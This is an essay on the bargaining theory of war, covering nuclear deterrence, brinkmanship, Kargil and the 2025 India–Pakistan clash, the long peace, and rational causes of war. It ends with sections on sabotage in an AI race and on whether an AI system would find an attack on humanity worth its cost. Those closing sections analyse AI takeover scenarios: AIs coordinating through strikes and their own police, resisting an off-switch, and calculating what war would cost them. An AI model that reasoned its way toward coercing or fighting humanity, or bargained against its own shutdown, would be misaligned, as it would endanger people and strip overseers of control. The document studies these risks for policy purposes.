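If both sides know that nuclear war would ruin them, neither can easily threaten to start one. In late 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened the Western powers' position in West Berlin, which was deep inside East Germany. According to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, American troops trying to reach the city would have met far stronger forces, but Thomas Schelling thought it unwise to threaten a full-scale nuclear attack at an early stage. The Soviet Union could reasonably doubt that an American president would sacrifice American cities for Berlin.

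Schelling answered that a government can threaten to raise the risk of war without threatening to start one deliberately. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and the tactic is known as brinkmanship. Suppose a disputed city is worth 10 to each side and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would choose war to get the city, but either would accept up to a 1% risk of war for it, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. One side can therefore send an armoured column down the road, knowing that this carries a 0.5% risk of an uncontrolled war. The other must either let the column through or take a further risk by stopping it. The side that cares more about the city would be willing to run more risk.

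Two governments that both regard nuclear war as a disaster can therefore still end up in one. If each crisis carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, twenty such crises carry a combined risk of about 18%. More destructive weapons make governments accept less risk in each crisis, but they do not eliminate it.

Jervis thought the fear of losing control, as well as the scale of the destruction, gave the superpowers a strong reason to be careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy worried more about human error than about Khrushchev's intentions. When an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, he said there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

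Jervis also cites a study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that states rarely challenged an opponent's deterrent threats unless they believed they could calculate and control the risks. The possibility of rapid escalation makes that belief harder to hold.

### Can nuclear weapons make small wars safer to start?

If neither side will risk nuclear war, both may feel free to fight on a smaller scale. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility, now called the stability–instability paradox, in 1965. It is in tension with brinkmanship, because if a small war might easily turn into a nuclear one, nuclear weapons should deter small wars too. Governments have less reason to avoid a small war when they are confident that it won't turn nuclear.

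India and Pakistan provide the best evidence. Both openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and by the following spring Pakistani troops had occupied heights near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. Estimates of Pakistani deaths range from about 450 into the thousands.

India fought hard but kept the war small. It ordered its air force not to cross the line and opened no second front. In 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, it had answered a similar infiltration into Kashmir by invading Pakistan's Punjab province. The paradox predicts this contrast, since Pakistan could start a limited war and nuclear weapons helped keep India from expanding it. But the 1965 infiltration shows that Pakistan didn't need nuclear weapons to try this, and India had another reason for restraint in 1999, because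 staying on its own side of the line won it American support.

The two countries fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites, some deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, and over the next three days both sides used missiles, drones and aircraft. India hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. The fighting killed fewer than 100 people, according to each government's count of its own dead.

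Nuclear weapons may have helped to end the fighting quickly, but they did not stop India from attacking a nuclear power's territory. India has gone further each time. After attacks on its forces, it sent soldiers a short way across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019. After the killings at Pahalgam, it struck targets across much of Pakistan. If each government treats its last escape as proof that the next step is safe, they may not learn where the limit is until they have crossed it.

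None of these conflicts came close to the scale of the 1971 war, in which thousands of soldiers died and Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. That is consistent with the view that nuclear weapons prevent large wars between their owners and allow small ones. The statistical evidence is mixed on whether this pattern holds more widely. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear states were less likely to fight major wars and more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question in 2015 and found no clear effect on either. There have been very few such pairs, so neither result is secure.

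### Is there a long peace to explain?

The great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. Fear of ruin is an obvious explanation, but the peace might also be luck. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes an author who, about sixty years before the First World War, took Britain's recent run of nearly forty years of peace as evidence that wars were becoming rarer.

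In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset tested whether the years since 1945 were unusual. Of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, he classed the top quarter as large, meaning those that killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen years.

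Clauset then simulated what the record might look like if nothing had changed. He kept the start dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew the size of each at random from the sizes of the historical wars. In 62% of the simulations, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Long runs of small wars are normal because the sizes of wars vary so widely. He compares this variation to heights in a world where most people are 17 centimetres tall and one American is as tall as the Empire State Building.

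He calculates that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could confidently rule out chance. He accepts that how often states fight large wars may have changed, but argues that any change cannot have been dramatic. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites other statistical studies that do find changes, several of which date one to around 1950.

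Clauset's test also covers all wars between states, whereas nuclear deterrence is mainly supposed to prevent wars between great powers. By one narrow count there were seven of those between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 1%. But seven wars are too few to establish the rate, and if the true rate were half as high, the chance would be 11%. It would also be higher if such wars tend to come in clusters, as they did between 1853 and 1871. Even so, the great-power peace is more likely to have a cause than Clauset's result alone suggests, though it could still be luck.

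### Fear of ruin, contentment and the rewards of peace

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without the bomb. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and nobody who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union were the big winners of that war and had little left to fight for. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to direct conquest. Both sides expected any war in Europe to become long and ruinous, whether or not it became nuclear.

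Mueller thought American industry was a strong deterrent by itself. Even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the United States from building up its forces across the Atlantic, as it had after 1941. Stalin knew how much American factories could produce, because they had supplied his own army with more than 400,000 trucks and over half a pound of food per soldier per day. Mueller compared a conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor and a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth, since anyone reasonably happy with life would do neither.

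Jervis replied that the difference in destructiveness between nuclear and conventional war matters. Most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War, and many later prospered, but it is unclear whether a society could recover from a nuclear war at all. With conventional weapons, at least one side can also hope for a quick victory, like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967, and an attacker who expects one will not be deterred by the destruction a long war would bring.

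The bargaining model helps show where Mueller and Jervis differ. Conventional weapons are enough to deter a state whose share of the disputed resources already matches its chance of victory, but they may not deter one that holds little and expects to win. If Mueller is right that the Soviet Union was content, the Cold War was an easy test for nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons would have mattered most against a power like Nazi Germany, and no such power has faced a nuclear-armed rival that could destroy it. Jervis agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied and warned that deeply dissatisfied states might be less cautious with nuclear weapons than the superpowers had been.

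The historian Azar Gat questions whether war's growing destructiveness explains the peace at all. He argues that the wars of the industrial age were no more destructive than earlier ones relative to population and wealth. The Thirty Years' War, for example, may have killed a higher proportion of Germans than either world war did. He thinks countries fought less because peace became more profitable. Before industrialisation economies hardly grew, so a ruler who wanted more wealth usually had to take it from someone else. Afterwards a country could grow rich by investing and trading.

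In the first section's example, an attacker that holds 50 units prefers war because it expects 56 from fighting. If its peacetime income grows by 2% a year, its 50 units will become 61 in a decade. If war would deprive it of that growth, peace becomes the better choice, even though the war is no more destructive than before.

Gat's account explains why great-power wars were already becoming less frequent in the nineteenth century, a decline that nuclear weapons cannot explain. It explains the wars of 1914 and 1939 less well, since industrial countries fought each other on a huge scale. Gat answers that protectionism and closed empires made some governments doubt that they could prosper through trade. If so, the peace depends on markets staying open, because a country that expects its rivals to shut it out has less to gain from peace.

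Russia's war in Ukraine gives some evidence for Jervis. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine but refused to send troops to fight, and President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. Mueller could attribute this caution to the fear of any large war, but NATO's conventional forces were much stronger than Russia's, so NATO would have had far less to fear from intervening if Russia had no nuclear weapons. Those weapons probably helped to prevent a war between great powers by protecting Russia, even though it had attacked its neighbour.

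## Why rational parties fight when both expect to lose by it

If war causes any losses, some settlement would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Governments may still fight because they fail to find that settlement or because one of them would not keep it. Fearon argued that nothing else can cause a war between fully rational governments that each act for their whole country. Real governments may also fight because their leaders escape the losses or misjudge them. Greater destruction makes war less likely in all these cases, but the amount needed to prevent war varies enormously.

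### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20% of them. The attacker puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while the defender puts its own at 0.7. The attacker then expects 64 from war and the defender 56, and neither will settle for less. Together they require at least 120, but there is only 100 to divide, so the bargaining range is empty.

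If war would destroy 40%, the attacker would settle for 48 and the defender for 42. These add up to 90, so a settlement is possible again even though both sides are as confident as before. In general, if the two estimates add up to s, a settlement is possible when d exceeds 1 − 1/s. Here s is 1.5, so war must destroy more than a third. If both sides are certain of victory, s is 2, and they can still settle if they expect war to destroy more than half.

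Fearon asks how rational governments could disagree so much. With the same information they should reach the same estimate, so each must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops or what its allies have promised. They could compare what they know and then settle, but each also wants good terms. A weak government therefore has reason to claim that it is strong, and a strong one may need to keep its plans secret.

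His example is the Russo-Japanese War. In early 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It had repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government made no real concessions because it did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct this mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

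A better negotiating procedure can't always prevent a war that both sides expect to lose by, according to Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024). If both sides know the balance of power and hide only how much they mind fighting, a mediator can propose dividing the resources in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If they hide their strength, there may be no division that every possible kind of opponent would accept. Strong states then need a larger share to keep them from fighting, but weak states will claim to be strong if they risk nothing by it. A demand for a larger share must therefore carry some risk of war. This difficulty disappears if war would destroy at least half of everything, because an equal division is then at least as good for each side as certain victory.

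### Bluffing about the will to fight

Two sides can agree about their chances and still end up at war. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and one makes a demand without knowing whether war would cost its opponent 10 or 40, which it thinks equally likely. The opponent would give up to 60 to avoid fighting if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 40.

A demand for 60 is therefore safe, while a demand for 90 has a 50% chance of leading to war. If war would cost the demanding side 10, it expects 40 from fighting, so the larger demand is worth 65 on average (half of 90 plus half of 40). A rational government would make that demand and accept the risk of a war it would rather avoid. It would choose the safe demand if war would cost it more than 20.

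A state can't remove the risk of war by announcing how much it would lose in one, because a state that dreads war gains by denying it. Governments can make their threats more believable by mobilising troops or promising voters they will stand firm. But these actions convince others largely because they make it harder to back down, which also makes war more likely.

In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany had backed Austria-Hungary and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Britain did not give a stronger warning until 29 July, by which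 time Austria-Hungary and Germany would have found it difficult to retreat.

Powell thinks hidden information explains the start of many conflicts better than it explains long wars, since each side learns a great deal about the other in a few years of fighting. He also doubts that it explains Britain's decision to fight in 1939. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that nothing they were willing to concede would be enough. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to peace, learning more about Hitler should have made a settlement easier.

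### A settlement that one side will not keep

In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some settlement to war, but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose two sides dispute resources that yield 1 each year for T years. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.8 but would certainly lose a war in any later year. War permanently destroys a share d of the resources.

If the declining side attacks now, it expects 0.8 × T × (1 − d). Both sides would do better if the declining side received 0.8 every year without a war. But from the second year the rising side could demand everything, and the declining side couldn't resist. If the rising side can't commit itself not to do this, the most the declining side can get from peace is the whole of the first year's yield, which is 1. It therefore attacks if 0.8 × T × (1 − d) is more than 1.

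Peace requires war to destroy more than 37.5% of the resources when T is 2, and more than 93.75% when T is 20. In the longer case, even a war that destroyed 90% would be worth starting for the declining side, which would expect 1.6 from war and at most 1 from peace.

This calculation follows Fearon in assuming that the rising side dictates all the later terms. That may be too pessimistic, because a later war would also harm the rising side, which would rather give up a share of up to d each year than fight for everything. Powell's condition for war includes every concession the rising side would prefer to fighting. The declining side can then get as much as 1 + (T − 1)d from peace, so much less destruction is enough to prevent an attack.

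| Years the resources last (T) | Destruction needed for peace if the rising side dictates later terms | Destruction needed if it concedes all it would lose by fighting later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 23% |
| 5 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 93.75% | 43% |

The figure in the last column never rises above about 44%, however long the resources last. More generally, for patient states under Powell's condition, no loss of power is large enough to make war unavoidable if war destroys at least half of everything. The concessions depend on the declining side's bargaining position and on a later war being as destructive as one fought now. If the rising side expects to become strong enough to win a later war with few losses, it will have little reason to concede anything, and the higher figures apply.

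The better a declining state's future looks, the less destructive war has to be to keep it at peace. If the state would still have a 0.4 chance of winning a later war, and T is 20, the destruction needed for peace would fall from 93.75% to 88% when the rising side dictates terms, and from 43% to 27% when that side makes every concession it can.

Fearon argues that in a preventive war of this kind, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. It doesn't have to hate its rival or even fear invasion. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 to stop it from gaining enough control over oil to pressure countries that depended on oil, not because it expected Iraqi troops to land in America.

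Russia had a similar problem before 1914. It might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria-Hungary would not attack before it grew stronger. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there despite its promise. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the problem did make them more willing to risk war.

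A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some of what made it stronger. For this reason, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. But concessions can also create a commitment problem if the land given up would help the other side fight the next war. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad in 1939 partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

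States can often handle such shifts through a series of small concessions. Powell finds that the danger comes from a sudden, large jump in the enemy's chances of winning, such as from the loss of a mountain pass. If the state that wants more territory can dictate terms, even a small jump may lead to war between patient states. If its opponent can dictate terms, war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys 20%, which is more than the loss of all but a few mountain passes would cause.

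Keeping the peace can also be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two spend on arms. If arms permanently took 10% of their combined resources, at least one of them would prefer a war that destroyed 5% and ended the need for arms. Eisenhower did not start such a war, and Soviet nuclear weapons soon made one far more dangerous.

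### Attacking first out of fear

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side is in long-term decline, if attacking first improves the odds enough. Suppose two equally strong sides each hold 50 of a total of 100, and whichever attacks first has a 0.7 probability of winning everything that survives the war. If war destroys 20% of the total, each side expects 56 from a surprise attack. No division of 100 can give both sides 56, so neither can trust the other to keep the peace. If war destroys more than about 29%, a surprise attack is worth less than 50, and an equal division can last.

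Fear can still lead to war at higher levels of destruction. Suppose two sides each hold 50, and war destroys 40% of the total. If both wait, each keeps its 50. If only one attacks, it can expect 42 and its victim 18. If both attack at once, each can expect 30. Attacking is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 40% likely to attack. If war destroys 60%, that likelihood must exceed about 73%. The threshold keeps rising with more destruction, but a side that is certain it will be attacked still does better by attacking too.

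A few governments may be determined to attack, and the others can't tell which ones they are. Baliga and Sjöström call the result the Hobbesian trap. The most nervous of the peaceful governments attack to protect themselves, which makes slightly calmer governments afraid too. Under some assumptions every government attacks, including all those that would have preferred peace. Honest communication can sometimes help, but in general only a binding treaty removes the danger.

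Some historians explain the rush to war in 1914 this way. Fearon is more doubtful, because Europe's governments had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July and worried about striking first only late in the crisis. He thinks the advantage of attacking first usually makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the bargaining range. That fits the Russo-Japanese War. The quarrel over Korea had other causes, but Japan's hope of a successful surprise attack gave it another reason to conceal its strength.

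### Why do these wars end?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that rationalist theories cannot predict which crises will become wars. If two governments could foresee that a dispute would end in war, they would have good reason to settle it first. The deciding factor must therefore be something they can't observe, and outside researchers usually know even less. Scholars may be able to identify disputes in which war is possible, but Gartzke compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. His argument is stronger against predicting wars than against explaining them afterward, since archives may later reveal what each side was hiding.

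Gartzke also thinks commitment problems explain the start of wars better than their end. Suppose a declining state attacks and cripples its rival. The attacker is now the stronger side, so the rival has no reason to trust its promises. If only trustworthy promises can end the war, the two would keep fighting until one of them no longer can. He adds that the prospect of such a long and ruinous war should deter most governments from starting it. He therefore expects preventive wars to be rare but very destructive.

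In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) calculate that most wars between states from 1816 to 1991 (67 of 104) ended without total victory, while both sides could still fight. They accept Gartzke's criticism of the usual theory but try to show how fighting could solve a commitment problem.

In one model, a war is a series of battles with negotiations in between, and a side that attacks by surprise is more likely to win the next battle. Because both sides want to end the war quickly, neither can convincingly threaten to answer a surprise attack with a long war. Surprise attacks therefore seem to carry little risk, and agreements fail. As the fighting uses up resources, there is less to gain from another attack and the threat to fight on becomes more believable, so peace may become possible.

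As a war goes on, the two sides may spend more than the prize was worth, and both can end up worse off than when they started. This can happen even if neither side misjudges anything, because at each stage only future losses and gains matter, as in Russia's decision whether to keep fighting in Ukraine.

### Leaders who take the gains

A government can also find war worthwhile because other people bear the costs. In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli compared a leader's share of the gains from war with the leader's share of the costs. If each leader's two shares are equal and treaties are enforceable, some payment from one country to the other can always prevent war. If a leader's share of the gains is much larger, there may be no payment that works.

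The attacker in the first section holds 50, wins with probability 0.7 and expects war to destroy 40%. On average it would gain 20 before destruction and lose 28 to destruction, so the country should stay at peace. But a ruler who takes 5% of the gains and bears 2% of the losses would gain 1 and lose 0.56. In this example, war benefits any ruler whose share of the gains is more than 1.4 times his share of the losses.

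Concessions might still satisfy this ruler, unless he can gain something from war that they can't provide. Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war. Suppose its chance of keeping power is 50% in peacetime and 90% after a victory, and whoever rules must give the other faction a tenth of the country's resources. If war would destroy 20%, the attacking country as a whole would be better off accepting anything above 56 than fighting. But the ruling faction would demand about 92, because a settlement leaves it with a much greater risk of losing power than a victory would. The defender would concede at most 76, so the two countries would fight. They could settle only if war destroyed more than about 31%.

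Argentina's military government faced large protests three days before it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. The protests can't fully explain the decision, because the government had already planned the operation. Crowds celebrated the landing, but President Galtieri lost office within days of the Argentine surrender. Leaders can lose power for starting a war that goes badly, but this risk deters them less if they expect to lose power anyway.

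Jackson and Morelli also found that a country may benefit from a leader who is too willing to fight, because its opponents must offer more to keep the peace. Citizens may support such a leader for good reasons and still end up in a war they did not want.

### Expecting a quick victory

Destruction deters only governments that expect it. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer examined decisions about whether to attack in the Second World War and the Arab–Israeli conflict. He found that deterrence usually failed when the attacker believed it could win quickly and with few losses, often through a blitzkrieg, a rapid armoured breakthrough. Governments that expected a long war of attrition were much more cautious.

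Hitler, for example, wanted to attack France in November 1939, but his generals objected, and he postponed the offensive partly because of the weather. By the following May the army had a new plan to break through the Ardennes, which offered a real prospect of quick victory. Germany did defeat France quickly, but the same hope misled it when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

The attacker in the first section's example would choose war if it expected 10% destruction, but it would have stayed at peace if it had known that war would destroy half. Governments can make such mistakes even without secret information, because war is complicated and two governments may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon points out that rational leaders who meet a surprisingly firm opponent should sometimes lower their estimate of their own chance of victory, but he knew of no clear case of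 this in any international crisis. This suggests that poor reasoning may cause more disagreement about military strength than hidden information does.

Mearsheimer's evidence supports the idea that expected destruction deters attacks, but it doesn't show that governments predict destruction well. Leaders who already want to attack may ask their generals for a plan for a quick victory and believe it too readily.

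### Preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

The commitment problem could be especially severe between states competing to develop superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to use AI to dominate the others.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* why a small lead in AI might become decisive. If AI systems could conduct AI research without human help, the leading state might improve its systems much faster than anyone else. It could then develop new weapons, and perhaps defences that made its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Even if it promised to use its lead peacefully, its rivals could not enforce the promise. American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

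This resembles the example with T at 20, except that the period of weakness might have no end. A powerful enough AI might also let its owner win a later war with little damage to itself, so the owner would have little reason to make concessions. In that case, a rival might prefer even a war that destroyed 90% of everything to waiting. The argument depends on how decisive the lead would be. If the rival's nuclear forces would survive an attack, the leading state would still fear a war and have reason to bargain.

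In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical about such a lead. They noted in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. Nobody has seen this happen, but a government that believed the forecast could attack because of it, even if the forecast was wrong.

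Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use this incentive to attack as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable a rival's project before it produced a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The milder measures would do far less harm than a war, so a state that would never start a nuclear war over AI might still use them.

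MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, it relies on sabotage before a rival succeeds rather than retaliation after an attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The threat may therefore be too weak to stop a state from trying. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 and the project costs 1. Even with a 95% chance of sabotage, the attempt is worth 5 on average, five times its cost.

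Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter. It would slow a state's AI project and force the state to spend money on protection, and a rival could respond more severely if the state persisted. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay AI, but MAIM would then depend on rivals actually attacking one another's projects, perhaps repeatedly, and each attack could lead to a wider conflict.

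Rivals would also have to know when to act. Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the use of a nuclear weapon, and that MAIM has nothing comparable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says such a regime must identify a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months or years. They propose fully automated AI research as one red line. They also argue that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, since the United States has deterred major cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would trigger retaliation.

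A power cut is much easier to notice than a research breakthrough inside a data centre. Governments would have reason to hide their progress from anyone who might sabotage it, so a rival with poor intelligence could attack too early or wait too long. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the incentive to attack, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may also feel pressure to carry it out when the evidence is uncertain.

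Better security could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to strengthen their defences in ways that rivals would see as seriously escalatory. A government that followed this advice would have to leave a valuable project open to attack and trust its rivals not to abuse the opportunity, which is another commitment problem. Weak security would also make the AI models easier to steal.

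States with weak AI programmes might have the strongest reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. Mutual sabotage between the United States and China would do little to reassure such a country unless it could see that neither was about to gain a decisive lead.

Inspecting data centres and checking where AI chips are located could make it harder for states to hide information or break promises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. States might also share advanced AI or its benefits, much as rising powers once let their rivals make compensating gains. These agreements would have to take effect before one state gained a decisive lead, because its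 rivals might be unable to enforce them afterwards.

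## Whether an AI system would find an attack on humanity worth its cost

Governments may go to war over advanced AI, but an AI system could also fight a war itself. If it weighs costs against gains, the destructiveness of war might restrain it too. In a July 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, Goldstein argues that the costs would give both sides a reason to make a deal. He still sees a significant risk of war, because humans and AI systems would lack much of what helps human states reach and keep deals.

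### Which AI systems would need to bargain

Goldstein considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers across much of the economy and carry out long, complicated plans. He assumes that its goals would conflict with people's. Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour during training, so the system may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the one they intended. Power and resources are also useful for almost any goal, so even an AI with a harmless aim could compete with people for them.

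He also assumes that the AI can reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning around it, and that its power is roughly human-level. A much weaker system would pose little risk to people, while a much stronger one would have little reason to bargain, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows.

The simple bargaining model treats the share of everything that war would destroy (d) and the AI's chance of winning (p) as independent, so it leaves out any link between them. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of everything. It then expects about 98 of every 100 units from fighting. The inefficiency result still holds, because some settlements are better for both sides than war, but they all leave humanity with only about 1 to 2 units, so the result is almost worthless to people.

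Goldstein calls human-level power a wide middle range. But if AI systems passed through it in a few months, there would be little time for bargaining to help.

Goldstein argues that a war between AI and humanity requires only one AI system, or a group that can act together, with enough power to compete with a state. Other AI systems would not have to join. Such a group might start with labor strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research and eventually run its own police forces. AI systems could also fight a civil war inside a weak state without a government of their own.

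### Why a deal might fail

Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side would have past cases to learn from. Scores on AI benchmarks don't measure the chance of winning a war, and developers cannot easily tell from an AI's inner workings what it will do in a new situation. Goldstein accepts that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and so still agree about the odds. But they may analyse the same evidence very differently, and leaders who think of AI as a tool may regard their own victory as certain. If they do, and the AI gives itself an even chance, then by the formula from the last section a settlement is possible only if war would destroy more than a third of everything.

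The balance of power would also keep shifting. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humanity, as the declining side in a commitment problem, would then have a motive for preventive war, and an AI that expected such a war might attack first.

Sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous. Goldstein cites tests in which larger models abruptly succeeded at tasks that smaller ones had failed completely. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under finer measures. If so, AI progress is more predictable than those tests suggest, but breaking into a military network is also all-or-nothing, so gradual improvement could still suddenly change the odds of victory.

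Some of the most likely disputes would be over power. An AI might want to improve its abilities, and people might want it to have a reliable off-switch. A concession on either point would strengthen one side in the next negotiation, much as the islands Stalin demanded from Finland would have strengthened the Soviet Union.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Schelling argued that enemies often keep a war small without a formal agreement, by not crossing obvious lines such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

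Many of the limits that warring sides usually observe might not matter to an AI. It may have no civilians, so people could not offer to spare its civilians in exchange for it sparing theirs. Biological weapons would not hurt it. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people.

This seems too pessimistic about territory. Data centres, chip factories and power stations have definite locations, and both sides would need the power stations. An understanding not to attack the electricity grid would be at least as natural as many limits that human enemies have observed.

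### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities, war games involving AI, and research into how AI systems work internally. He would also limit how fast AI improves and prevent AI systems from improving one another. To set limits on fighting, he suggests separating civilian from military AI, publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a group of computers, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also favours more trade between people and AI, and democratic institutions that include AI systems, since democracies rarely fight each other.

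Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they find it harder to unite against people. But he also wants them to reason like humans, which would make them more alike. If they could not act together, they might also be unable to keep a collective promise, and people would have nobody to make a deal with. An AI state would solve that problem, but it would also be a more capable opponent.

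AI systems would be harder to include in a democracy than human voters are, because they can copy themselves. One vote per system might soon give AIs a permanent majority, but one vote per type of system might leave them with almost no influence.

Limiting AI progress is the most useful remedy if governments can enforce it, because it addresses the power shift directly. It is also the hardest to achieve, because the governments and companies that would have to slow down are racing each other.

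### What an AI would lose in a war

AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of about 16,000 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, and that faulty chips or their memory caused nearly half of them. Software can work around a broken chip, but somebody eventually has to replace it. People also run the power stations, mines and chip factories.

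An AI that killed most people before robots could maintain and build other machines would probably not last long itself. Victory would leave it worse off than peace, so peace would be rational even if it could win. But this reason for peace would disappear once robots could do that work.

An attacker also doesn't have to kill the people it depends on. Germany made French officials and workers serve its war effort, and an AI that seized power might do the same. Brooks argued that occupiers struggle to supervise skilled workers, but an AI that could watch every worker all the time would find supervision easier than a human army does.

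Other losses might not matter to an AI at all. An AI that did not care about people would count the deaths that made up so much of war's harm in earlier sections only as lost labour. It would not fall ill in a pandemic or starve in a famine. Soot from burning cities would threaten it mainly by dimming solar panels and killing the workers it needed. It might also keep copies of itself in many places, so losing one data centre could do it very little harm.

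In Fearon's version of the model, each side has its own costs of war, and these affect what settlement it would accept. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning them all. If war would cost each side 40, the AI would accept anything above 10. If war would cost humanity 40 but the AI only 2, the AI would demand at least 48. Humanity would concede up to 90 in either case. Humanity's losses are enough to make a settlement possible, but they give the AI no reason to accept a small share.

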